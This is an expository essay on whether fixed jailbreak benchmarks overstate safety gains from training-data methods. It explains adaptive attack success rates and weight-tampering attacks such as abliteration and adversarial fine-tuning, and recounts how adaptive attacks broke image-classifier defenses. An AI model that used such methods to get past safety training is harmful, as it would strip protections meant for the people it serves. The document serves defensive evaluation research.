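# Do Fixed Jailbreak Benchmarks Overstate the Robustness of Safety Methods Based on Training Data?

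## What an attack success rate measures

A jailbreak benchmark is a list of harmful requests that researchers send to a language model to see how often it complies. A judge, either a person or a second model, decides which answers are harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that draw a harmful answer. Developers use it to compare models and to show that safety measures work, including some that change a model's training text. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reported that removing, rewriting and adding training text reduced a small model's ASR from 38.8% to 8.4%.

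Most jailbreak benchmarks are fixed sets of prompts, written before the defense being tested existed and given to every model. An attacker can instead read about a defense, try something, look at the answer and try again. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs or tunes against the defense under test, knowing how it works. A defense that lowers the attack success rate on a fixed set may or may not do so against an adaptive attack.

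### Training, safety data and jailbreaks

Developers build a language model in stages. They first collect and clean a very large body of text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict that text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples, processed over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to refuse requests. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on selected examples and rewarding the answers they want. They usually also teach it to refuse harmful requests at this stage.

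A jailbreak is an attempt to get around those refusals. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) define it as submitting a modified version of a prompt that the model has learned to refuse, in order to get an on-topic answer to the original. They tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of early 2023, on 32 requests taken or adapted from the developers' own safety tests, so the models' safety training had already covered similar material. Their attacks succeeded on all 32 requests.

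Wei and colleagues offered two explanations for why jailbreaks work. First, a model learns to follow instructions and continue text fluently as well as to refuse, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Second, safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pretraining, so a model may have learned an encoding or a rare language from the web without ever seeing a refusal in it.

That second explanation makes the pretraining data an obvious place to intervene. The simplest intervention is filtering, or deleting documents that a classifier marks as harmful. Knowledge filtering is narrower and removes text on one dangerous subject so that the model never learns it. Developers can also keep harmful text but rewrite it with an explanation of the harm, or label it with a marker so that the model learns to distinguish it from other text. Or they can add new text, such as dialogues in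 which an assistant declines a request and explains why. Maini and colleagues combined these techniques with moral lessons in the form of web articles and called the result safety pretraining.

Developers normally use data-centric methods of this sort before ordinary safety training, not instead of it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering the pretraining corpus and then post-training separately on safety data. A finished model's ASR reflects both steps, so crediting a gain to the pretraining data requires a comparison model that had the same post-training but no changes to its pretraining data. Below, "untreated model" means a model of this kind.

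### The fixed rate and the adaptive rate

Take a model *M* and a fixed set of *n* prompts, *P*₁ to *P*ₙ. Write *M*(*P*) for the model's answer to prompt *P*. The judge *J* returns 1 if the answer is a harmful response to the request and 0 otherwise. The fixed ASR is the mean of the judge's verdicts:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{fixed}}(M)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J\big(P_i,\,M(P_i)\big)$$

For the adaptive rate, let *A* be a set of attacks and *B* a budget, meaning the number of attempts, queries or computing operations that the attacker may spend. Write *a*(*M*, *P*) for the answer that attack *a* draws from model *M* on request *P*. The attacker keeps the best result for each prompt:

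$$\mathrm{ASR}_{A,B}(M)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{a\in A\ \text{within}\ B}J\big(P_i,\,a(M,P_i)\big)$$

An attack in *A* can be a ready-made rewording or a search procedure. One such procedure is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method that uses a model's gradients to look for text that makes the model comply. Running the same procedure on two models will usually produce two different texts, so in that sense the attack is adapted to the model.

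Suppose *A* includes the option of sending the prompt unchanged. Then for every prompt, the maximum is at least as large as the verdict on the unchanged prompt, so the fixed ASR (the mean of those verdicts) is a lower bound on the adaptive ASR (the mean of the maxima). Some fixed sets contain prompts that already include an old jailbreak, and "unchanged" then means with that jailbreak left in. Most models generate text partly at random, so two runs of the same prompt can differ. In that case, the bound applies to the expected rates.

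The adaptive rate is itself only a lower bound on the success rate a larger set of attacks would achieve. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens, the word fragments that models read, than particles in the known universe, so no test can try them all.

The bound can be very loose even when the attacker has no skill. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an open model from 2023. With one attempt per request, the ASR was 0%. When they sent each request 100 times and counted it as a success if any answer was harmful, the ASR was 50%, according to a judge built on the model Qwen3. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success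 in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, so a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts.

A comparison of attack success rates is fair only if both sides get the same number of attempts per request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first method was scored on the best of 392 answers per request, and the second on a single answer. Averaging over attempts would remove that advantage, but it would also hide the requests that succeed on only one attempt in fifty. For this reason, *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports both the average success rate and the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded.

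The judge is also a large source of error. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data and found an ASR of 96.0% when they checked the answers for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when they used the Qwen3 judge. Many of the answers from one of the three models only translated the request back into English. Taking the maximum over 100 answers makes such errors worse, because one false positive is enough to count a request as broken. In the repetition experiment, the phrase check gave an ASR of 100%, while an informal reading by hand suggested the true figure was near 42%.

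Judges can also have different error rates on different models. If a judge catches a share *t* of a model's harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of its harmless ones, a model with a true rate α will have an expected measured rate of *t*α + *f*(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give a case in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. New training data may well change the style of a model's answers, so this problem can affect comparisons of treated and untreated models.

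### When a fixed set overstates a gain

Fixed ASR underestimates adaptive ASR for both the treated and the untreated model. The difference between the two models' fixed ASRs can therefore be either larger or smaller than the difference between their adaptive ASRs, so a claim of overstatement needs its own definition.

Let *U* be the untreated model and *T* the treated one. The fixed gain and the adaptive gain are

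$$G_{\mathrm{fixed}}=\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{fixed}}(U)-\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{fixed}}(T),\qquad G_{A,B}=\mathrm{ASR}_{A,B}(U)-\mathrm{ASR}_{A,B}(T)$$

For a given *A* and *B*, the fixed set overstates the gain when the adaptive gain is smaller than the fixed gain, meaning that the improvement over an untreated model shrinks once both models face attacks fitted to them. The two cases below are invented.

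| Invented case | Fixed ASR, untreated → treated | Fixed gain | Adaptive ASR, untreated → treated | Adaptive gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain mostly disappears | 40% → 8% | 32 points | 95% → 90% | 5 points |
| Gain survives | 40% → 8% | 32 points | 95% → 62% | 33 points |

A reader who saw only the fixed results could not tell the two cases apart. In the case where the gain survives, the treated model still complies with 62% of requests, compared with 8% on the fixed set, and few people would call it safe. But the treatment lowered the success rate by about as many percentage points as the benchmark indicated. Claims about ratios need a separate check. A developer who advertised a fivefold reduction, from 40% to 8%, would be wrong, because 95% to 62% is a reduction by a factor of about 1.5.

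Many reports of broken defenses lack the figures for an undefended model that this definition calls for. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) concerns a related attack, in which someone plants instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf. The highest ASR, averaged across defenses on one small model, rose from 21.7% under fixed attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. The fixed attacks clearly missed much of the defended models' vulnerability, but without matching figures for an undefended model, these averages cannot show how much of the defenses' advantage was lost.

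Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, ran the matching test. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already refused harmful requests and added two more defenses, SEAM and TAR. Both defenses are applied after pretraining, so the results don't show how well data-centric methods work, but the test design is right. The attack, called abliteration, removes an internal direction associated with refusal from the model's weights. For each request, the attackers kept the best of 96 settings.

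On the AdvBench prompt set, SEAM lowered the plain ASR from 5% to 0%, but under abliteration it lowered the ASR only from 97% to 96%. Fixed prompt sets can evidently understate a defense too. On BeaverTails, TAR lowered the plain ASR by 8 points (from 13% to 5%) and the ASR under abliteration by 59 points (from 85% to 26%). On HarmBench, the plain ASR was higher with TAR than with no defense (29% against 7%), but under abliteration it was 64 points lower with TAR.

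TAR warrants some caution. In separate experiments, Che and colleagues used it to make a model forget hazardous biology, and the resulting models often struggled with basic fluency. A model that cannot write a coherent answer will have a low ASR for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Attackers who write prompts and attackers who hold the weights

Someone has to choose *A* and *B*, and the choice amounts to a threat model: a statement of what the attacker knows, can access and can change, and what resources the attacker has. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes levels of access. An outside user of a commercial model may see only its answers. Some services also reveal the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next words. With full access, the attacker can inspect the weights and compute gradients. Nasr and colleagues also take the view, usual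 in computer security, that a test should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power. They think a defense should not count as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

A prompt attack changes only the text given to the model. Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can also change the model itself, which is called a tampering attack. Examples include abliteration and adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training on data chosen to restore harmful behavior or knowledge. An attacker with the weights can still write prompts, so their set *A* contains everything in the prompt writer's set and more. With an equal budget, their adaptive ASR is therefore at least as high as the prompt writer's.

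How far the ASR rises depends on how the defense changed the model. Che and colleagues applied representation rerouting, a post-training method meant to scramble how a model processes hazardous text, to a Llama model. They then tested the model's biology knowledge with four-option questions, on which guessing scores about 25%. The table gives accuracy rather than ASR, but the comparison has the same form.

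| Test condition | Untreated model | After representation rerouting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70% | 26% | 44 points |
| Best of five prompt attacks | 75% | 28% | 47 points |
| Best of six tampering attacks | 71% | 66% | 5 points |

The defense fully protected against people who could only write prompts but gave almost no protection against people who could alter the weights. Within 16 steps, fine-tuning undid the best methods of this type that Che and colleagues tested. That is too little training to teach a model much biology from scratch, so the knowledge had probably stayed in the weights and the methods had blocked the usual ways of reaching it.

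Knowledge filtering is meant to leave a model with no dangerous knowledge for an attacker to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that models pretrained without text on dangerous biology withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on such text. An attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge, which takes data as well as computing time. But the same models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker can get around filtering without access to the weights.

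Safety pretraining is harder to classify. It deliberately preserves much of the information in harmful text when rewriting it, and relies on the model's behavior being hard to change because it was learned early. Maini and colleagues tested this with benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data, in this case school mathematics. The fall in ASR from 38.8% to 8.4% comes from that test. Before the mathematics training, both the treated and untreated models had ASRs near zero on the fixed prompts. The headline figure therefore concerns accidental loss of safety behavior and doesn't show what adversarial fine-tuning would do.

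For open-weight models, that is a serious gap. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) notes that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies once the weights are public, and that a small number of harmful examples can undo it. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for such tests, observes that evaluators often examine only the unmodified model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, for which anyone had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

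## Image-classifier defenses and the attacks that broke them, 2014 to 2018

Several years before anyone built a jailbreak benchmark, researchers working on image classifiers found that defenses could withstand fixed attacks but fail against adaptive ones. An image classifier is a network that gives a picture a label, such as "truck" or "seven". From 2015 on, researchers published many defenses that did well against existing attacks, but others soon broke most of them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, that few had withstood adaptive attacks.

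Robustness is easier to study in images than in text. An attack succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label, so no judge has to decide whether it worked, and the attacker's limits can be stated as a maximum change to the image.

### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a network mislabel an image by changing it so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example. The altered image could also fool a second network trained on different images.

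Let *x* be an image with correct label *y*, and let *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) be the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answer of a network with weights θ is. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible while altering no pixel by more than ε:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

A common limit for small color photographs is 8 brightness levels out of 255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. No formula gives the best δ for a deep network, so attackers have to search for it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows:

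1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit. This is the projection.
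5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. The attacker can also restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

Steps 2 to 4 make up one update:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Suppose a pixel has brightness 100, the limit ε on the change is 8, and each step is 2. If the random start puts the pixel at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upward, the pixel moves to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size ε.

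*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness as deep networks. An invented linear example shows how tiny changes to many pixels can add up. The classifier chooses between two labels for images of 1,000 pixels. Raising any pixel by 1 moves the gap between the right label's score and the wrong label's by 0.2, up for some pixels and down for others. An image with a gap of 5 is classified correctly. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.03 in the harmful direction, each pixel lowers the gap by 0.006, and together they lower it by 6. The gap is now −1, so the classifier picks the wrong label.

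### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defense that seemed to stop attacks almost completely. A classifier first computes a raw score *z*ᵢ for each label and then turns the scores into probabilities. Papernot and colleagues added a temperature *T* to this last step:

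$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The developer trains a first network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for every training image. The developer then trains a second network with the same architecture, at the same temperature, on these probabilities instead of the original labels. For a badly written digit, the label "seven" might become 60% seven and 40% one. Distillation therefore changes the training data. The developer sets the temperature *T* back to 1 when deploying the second network.

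Papernot and colleagues tested the defense on two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs of ten kinds of object). They took 100 images from each and tried to make the network assign every image each of the nine wrong labels, changing at most 112 input values per attempt. At a temperature of 100, distillation reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

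All of these results came from one attack, which changes a few pixels at a time by a large amount. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks might do better, but thought it unclear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of distillation. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

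Carlini and Wagner (2016) published the first break the same month, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, and explained why the original attack had failed. During training, the formula divides every score by 100, and the network compensates by learning scores about 100 times larger. The average total size of the scores was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When *T* is set back to 1, such large scores give probabilities extremely close to 0 or 1, and the gradient becomes so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. Papernot and colleagues had measured the gradient shrinking by a factor of up to 10³⁰ and had taken this as a sign that the network had become less sensitive to small changes.

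The linear classifier from above shows how misleading that can be. If all its scores are multiplied by 100, the gap for the image becomes 500, and the gradient contains a factor of about *e*⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷, far below the smallest number that the 32-bit format can hold. The computer stores zero, whose sign is also zero, so PGD never moves the image from its starting point, however many steps it takes. If all the test images are like this one, the measured accuracy under attack is 100%. The true accuracy under attack is still 0%, because changing each pixel by 0.03 in the harmful direction now lowers the gap by 600. An attacker who divides the scores by 100 before computing the loss gets a usable gradient and needs only one step.

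*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) named this effect "gradient masking", in which a defense deprives the attacker of useful gradients without fixing the underlying weakness.

Carlini and Wagner's repair was hardly more complicated than the one in the example. They divided the scores by *T*, computed gradients from the resulting probabilities and slightly changed the rule for choosing pixels. The repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36 pixels on average. The defense's fixed gain was about 95 points, but its adaptive gain was about zero, because the original attack succeeded about 96% of the time on an undefended network.

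Later in 2016, Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the old attack altogether. Instead of fixing ε and maximizing the loss, they looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label *t*:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|+c\cdot f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}z_i(x')-z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big)$$

The function *f* compares raw scores, so its gradient remains useful even when the gradient of the probabilities does not. The constant *c* balances the size of the change against the need to fool the network, and κ sets how confident the network must be in the wrong answer. The attack succeeded on every image, whether or not the network was trained with distillation.

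This attack has no upper limit on how much it can change an image, so the size of the change matters too. Carlini and Wagner measured it as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Distillation raised the average change from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, which they considered almost no added security. Temperature did not affect the size of the change needed, although with the older attack a higher temperature had seemed to make the network steadily safer.

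They also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They built adversarial examples on an ordinary network, raised κ until that network was very confident in the wrong label, and gave the images to the distilled network. At κ = 40, nearly all of them fooled it. Dividing the scores by *T* did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

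### Ten detectors

Some researchers tried to flag adversarial examples for rejection with a second test, rather than make the classifier label them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten such detectors from seven papers. Three used an extra neural network, and the others looked for statistical differences between altered and natural images or checked whether blurring or randomness changed the label.

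Carlini and Wagner considered three kinds of attacker. The first attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. The second knows everything about the detector, including its weights. The third knows what kind of detector it is and how the developer trained it, but has no access to it.

Six of the ten worked much less well than their developers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. The developers had mostly tested against weak attacks, and a stronger one was enough to expose the problem. The table gives three cases. Distortion is the average size of the change the attacker needed, without and with the detector.

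| Detector and data | Weak attack, attacker unaware | Strong attack, attacker unaware | Attack fitted to the detector | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" label, MNIST | nearly 100% detected | 98.5% detected | 100% success | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Network reading inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 99% detected | 81% detected, with 28% false alarms | detector completely defeated | 0.169 → 0.227 |
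| Dropout randomness, MNIST | 96% detected | 75% detected | 98% success | 2.05 → 3.68 |

To fit an attack to a detector, Carlini and Wagner usually merged the detector and the classifier into one function. If the classifier has *N* labels with scores *z*ⱼ, and the detector's score *D*(*x*) is positive when it flags an image, they added one more label with the score

$$z_{N+1}(x)=\big(D(x)+1\big)\cdot\max_j z_j(x)$$

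When the detector flags an image, the extra label has the highest score. An image to which the merged function assigns one of the original *N* labels has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector, and the attacker can run the usual search on the merged function.

This recipe failed against the dropout detector, which runs the network 30 times with different neurons switched off at random and flags an image if the answers vary too much. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. A tester who stopped there could have reported that it withstood an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to their own loss function, whose size varied too widely for the search to work. With a new loss function, they searched for one image that fooled many randomized copies of the network at once, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. They still judged dropout the strongest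 of the ten detectors. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had to make changes five times larger to evade it, though a person still could not see them.

Another detector owed its success to a quirk of the test data. It used principal component analysis, which splits images into patterns ordered by how much they vary across the collection, to identify adversarial examples by their unusually heavy reliance on the patterns that vary least. This difference appeared on MNIST because almost every digit image has a completely black border, where the attacks had left faint marks. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border.

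Five of the ten detectors gave no protection against attacks tailored to them, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data. An attacker without access to the detector often did nearly as well. Against the detector that read inner layers, adversarial examples built on a copy trained on other data worked 84% of the time, and 98% of the time when the attacker allowed somewhat larger changes.

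### The ICLR 2018 defenses

By 2018 most developers of defenses were testing against iterative attacks such as PGD, often with full access to the weights. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine such defenses from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), excluding defenses with mathematical proofs of robustness. Seven relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits that each defense's developers had set for the attacker.

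Some of the defenses had no usable gradient because they contained a step that can't be differentiated. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces a pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Other defenses clean up the image before classifying it, for instance by compressing it or rebuilding it from patches of unaltered pictures.

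Athalye and colleagues got around such steps with a method they called backward pass differentiable approximation. Write the defended classifier as *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* is the cleaning step. The attacker runs the real *g* when computing the network's answer. When computing the gradient, the attacker pretends that *g* does nothing. That is nearly true, because a cleaning step has to return something close to the original image:

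$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\;\approx\;\nabla_{u} f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Each step then points in only roughly the right direction, but over many steps the errors matter little. If *g*(*x*) is not close to *x*, as with thermometer encoding, the attacker replaces *g* with a smooth function of similar shape. The attacker uses this substitute only to calculate the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the classifier's output, the attack became far weaker or failed.

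Other defenses were random. One resized each image by a random amount and padded it with black pixels in a random position. An attack fitted to one random draw may fail on the next. Athalye and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over many draws *t* from the defense's own distribution:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

The developers of the resizing defense had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random patterns as computationally impossible. The averaged attack reduced accuracy to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted a success only if the image fooled the classifier all ten times out of ten. Averaging ten draws per step was enough to break another defense, which randomly switches off neurons.

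The last group of defenses ran a long optimization on each image before classifying it, which made the gradient vanish or explode as it passed back through the steps. An attacker can sometimes avoid sending a gradient through this cleaning step by searching only among images that the step would leave unchanged. A simpler attack broke PixelDefend, which moves each image toward a more probable one, by treating the cleaning step as if it did nothing.

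The table compares the developers' results with those of the fitted attacks. ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The rows are not a ranking because their data and limits differ.

| Defense | Data | Accuracy under the developers' attack | Accuracy under the fitted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
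| Image cleaning, best version | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training alone | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

Defense-GAN, the partly broken defense, tries to replace each digit with the closest one that an image generator can produce. Its developers' attack had fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time, while the attack fitted to Defense-GAN succeeded 45% of the time. Athalye and colleagues found that they could completely break an idealized version that always picked the closest digit. The real version doesn't always find the closest digit, which made it harder to attack.

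The second row is the most instructive for comparing methods. Adversarial training, described below, gave 47% accuracy by itself. Adding thermometer encoding seemed to raise that to 80% in the original test, but under the fitted attack the combination got 30%, less than adversarial training alone.

The developers' own figures contained a warning. Adversarial examples borrowed from a different network had cut the accuracy of the combined defense to 67%, while a direct attack with full access to the weights had cut it only to 80%. An attacker with more access should never do worse, so the direct attack must have been failing for some technical reason. Athalye and colleagues listed other signs of masked gradients:

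- A single-step attack beats an iterative one.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search has missed.
- A larger ε doesn't raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.

The last sign is decisive because an attacker with no limit can replace the picture entirely. Mądry and colleagues used a similar argument against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who may change every pixel by just over 0.5 can turn any picture into the same plain gray image, and no classifier can label that image correctly 70% of the time.

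### Why adversarial training held up

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem described at the start of this section. For each batch of training images, the developer runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the images PGD found. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per batch, and the trained network labeled 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step attack. Athalye and colleagues could not push accuracy below what Mądry and colleagues had reported, and they found none of the signs of masked gradients. They also could not lower the reported figure for a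 related method at the same conference, although that figure was much lower to begin with.

The quality of the search during training seems to have made the difference. Mądry and colleagues also trained networks against the single-step attack, and with a large ε these networks learned to handle that attack's examples but had no resistance to PGD. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains that a network can reduce its training loss either by becoming robust or by making the single-step attack produce poor adversarial examples, and the second is a form of gradient masking. Against a network trained this way, the attack produced images that even undefended networks classified easily.

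Projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative search with random starts, is much harder to mislead. Mądry and colleagues tested it by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the losses were all very similar, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that PGD usually finds something close to the worst case that any gradient-based attack could find. They acknowledged that this isn't a proof, because a much worse image could still exist that gradient-based searches don't reach.

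Distillation and adversarial training both change the data that a network learns from. In distillation, the developer fixes the new labels before the second network starts training, while in adversarial training the developer keeps generating new examples from the network's current mistakes. Safety pretraining is closer to distillation in this respect, because developers write the refusals and moral lessons in advance. It won't necessarily fail in the same way, but the good record of adversarial training is not evidence that safety pretraining works.

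Even after adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 network misclassified more than half of the attacked images. The training also lowered its accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that some trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable in a simple setting. Adversarial training also needs larger networks. When Mądry and colleagues tried it on very small ones, the networks gave every image the same label. Training takes several times as much computation as usual because each batch requires several rounds of attack.

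The protection is also specific to the attack the developer anticipated. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply when changes went slightly beyond that limit. It kept some resistance when they measured the total change over all pixels, but Athalye and colleagues cite later work in which training against per-pixel limits gave only limited protection under other measures. The underlying weakness has not gone away, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) attempts to explain it mathematically.

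## Evaluation rules and the role of training data in image robustness, 2019 to 2024

Researchers who broke the early image defenses kept finding the same few mistakes in the developers' tests. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues listed checks for these mistakes that developers can run on their own attacks before they publish. Over the next five years, other researchers built a standard set of attacks and tested whether better training data alone could make a classifier robust. The work on training data is the closest parallel in image research to safety methods based on training data.

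### The 2019 checks

Most of the checks rest on the fact that extra options can't hurt an attacker who uses them well. Let *S*(ε) be the share of test images that the best possible attack can turn into errors while changing no pixel by more than ε. An attacker with a larger limit can still make every smaller change, so

$$\varepsilon_1\le\varepsilon_2\;\Rightarrow\;S(\varepsilon_1)\le S(\varepsilon_2)$$

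A real attack finds only some of the adversarial examples that exist. If its success rate drops when ε increases, it has missed examples that the larger ε allows, and the developer has to fix the attack before concluding anything about the defense.

An attack that can change an image without limit must succeed every time, so the size of the change it needed is more informative than its success rate. Accuracy should collapse well before the limit is removed. On CIFAR-10, changes of 0.2 per pixel already make most photographs unrecognizable. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep raising the limit, ε, until the attack succeeds on every image, and to publish the full curve of accuracy against ε.

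By the same reasoning, an attack that uses the model's weights must do at least as well as one that doesn't. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the two image by image. If only the attack without the weights succeeds on an image, the gradient search failed on that image, even if the averages look normal.

Evaluators also need to combine results from several attacks image by image. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the test images, a developer who reports only the best single attack will publish a success rate of 50%, even though an attacker who tries both will succeed on every image. The adaptive ASR takes the attacker's best result for each prompt for the same reason.

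Some of the other checks test the attack itself:

- Double the number of search steps. If the success rate rises, the search had not finished.
- Run any newly invented attack on a defense that others have already broken. If it fails there too, its failure on the new defense means nothing.
- If the defense is random, fix the random choices and confirm that the attack works, then bring the randomness back gradually.

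Carlini and colleagues warned against judging a defense by whether it satisfies every item on the list. They wrote that a worthless defense could do so and that some of the strongest defenses, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, did not.

### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

By 2020 nearly all developers tested their defenses with attacks that they called adaptive, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences, most of which had been tested this way, and got around all of them using only known techniques. Two of the cases show how an adaptive attack can still fail to break a vulnerable defense.

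Mixup Inference blends each image with other pictures before classifying it. For an image *x*, it makes 15 blends with randomly chosen pictures *s*ₖ that have other labels, and averages the network's scores *z*:

$$\hat z(x)=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15}z\big(0.6\,x+0.4\,s_k\big)$$

Blending shrinks any adversarial change to 60% of its size, and the developers hoped that moving the image so far would disrupt whatever effect the change still had. The underlying network, already trained with a form of adversarial training, labeled 42.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. With blending, it labeled 63.4% correctly against an attacker who ignored the defense and about 57% against the developers' adaptive attack.

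The adaptive attack ran PGD several times on the same image and averaged the resulting changes. But each run was a weak attack, and averaging weak attacks is unlikely to produce a much stronger one. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in the attack itself, using a gradient averaged over the blends at every step. Fifty steps reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The defense's advantage over the same network without blending shrank from about 14.5 percentage points to 1.4.

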